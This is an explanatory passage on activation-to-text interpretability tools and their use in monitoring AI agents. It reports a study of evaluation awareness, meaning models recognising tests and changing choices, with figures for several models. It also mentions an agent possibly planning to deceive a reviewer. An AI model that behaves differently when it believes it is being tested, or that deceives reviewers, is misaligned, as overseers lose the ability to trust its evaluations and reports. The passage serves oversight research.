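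Even an accurate list of words doesn't show how the words are connected. If "test", "reviewer" and "hide" appear while an agent edits a file, the agent may be planning to deceive a reviewer, or it may be writing a test that hides a window from a reviewer. A person or a language model has to turn the words into a claim, and a language model can fabricate the connection.

A tool that writes sentences about activations can fabricate without this extra step. It has learned to produce fluent descriptions, and will probably produce one even when the activations contain too little information to support it, much as a model invents a birthday when it lacks the data. A false description is also harder to catch than an invented quotation, because there is no written record of what the model was "thinking" to check it against.

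cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic uses internal readings to find out whether a model treats a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts from an automated audit reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

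The true share depends on error rates that are difficult to measure. Suppose the process catches 80% of the transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice. If it also wrongly includes 10% of the others, the true share behind the 43% is 47%. If it wrongly includes 30%, the true share is 26%. The increase from one model to the next may be more reliable than the share for any one model, but only if the tools are equally accurate on all four models. cheema also objects that Anthropic's wording makes the results hard to interpret, and that the company offers little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

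Researchers can test a translation by giving a model a secret, asking it a question that requires the secret, and checking whether the secret appears in the translation. They can also weaken the activity that was translated as "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. If it doesn't, the translation may still be accurate, but that activity wasn't the reason for the behaviour. Neither test is practical for every alarm. In daily use, a reviewer can use a translation to decide where in a long log to look and what to look for, then check the commands the agent actually ran.
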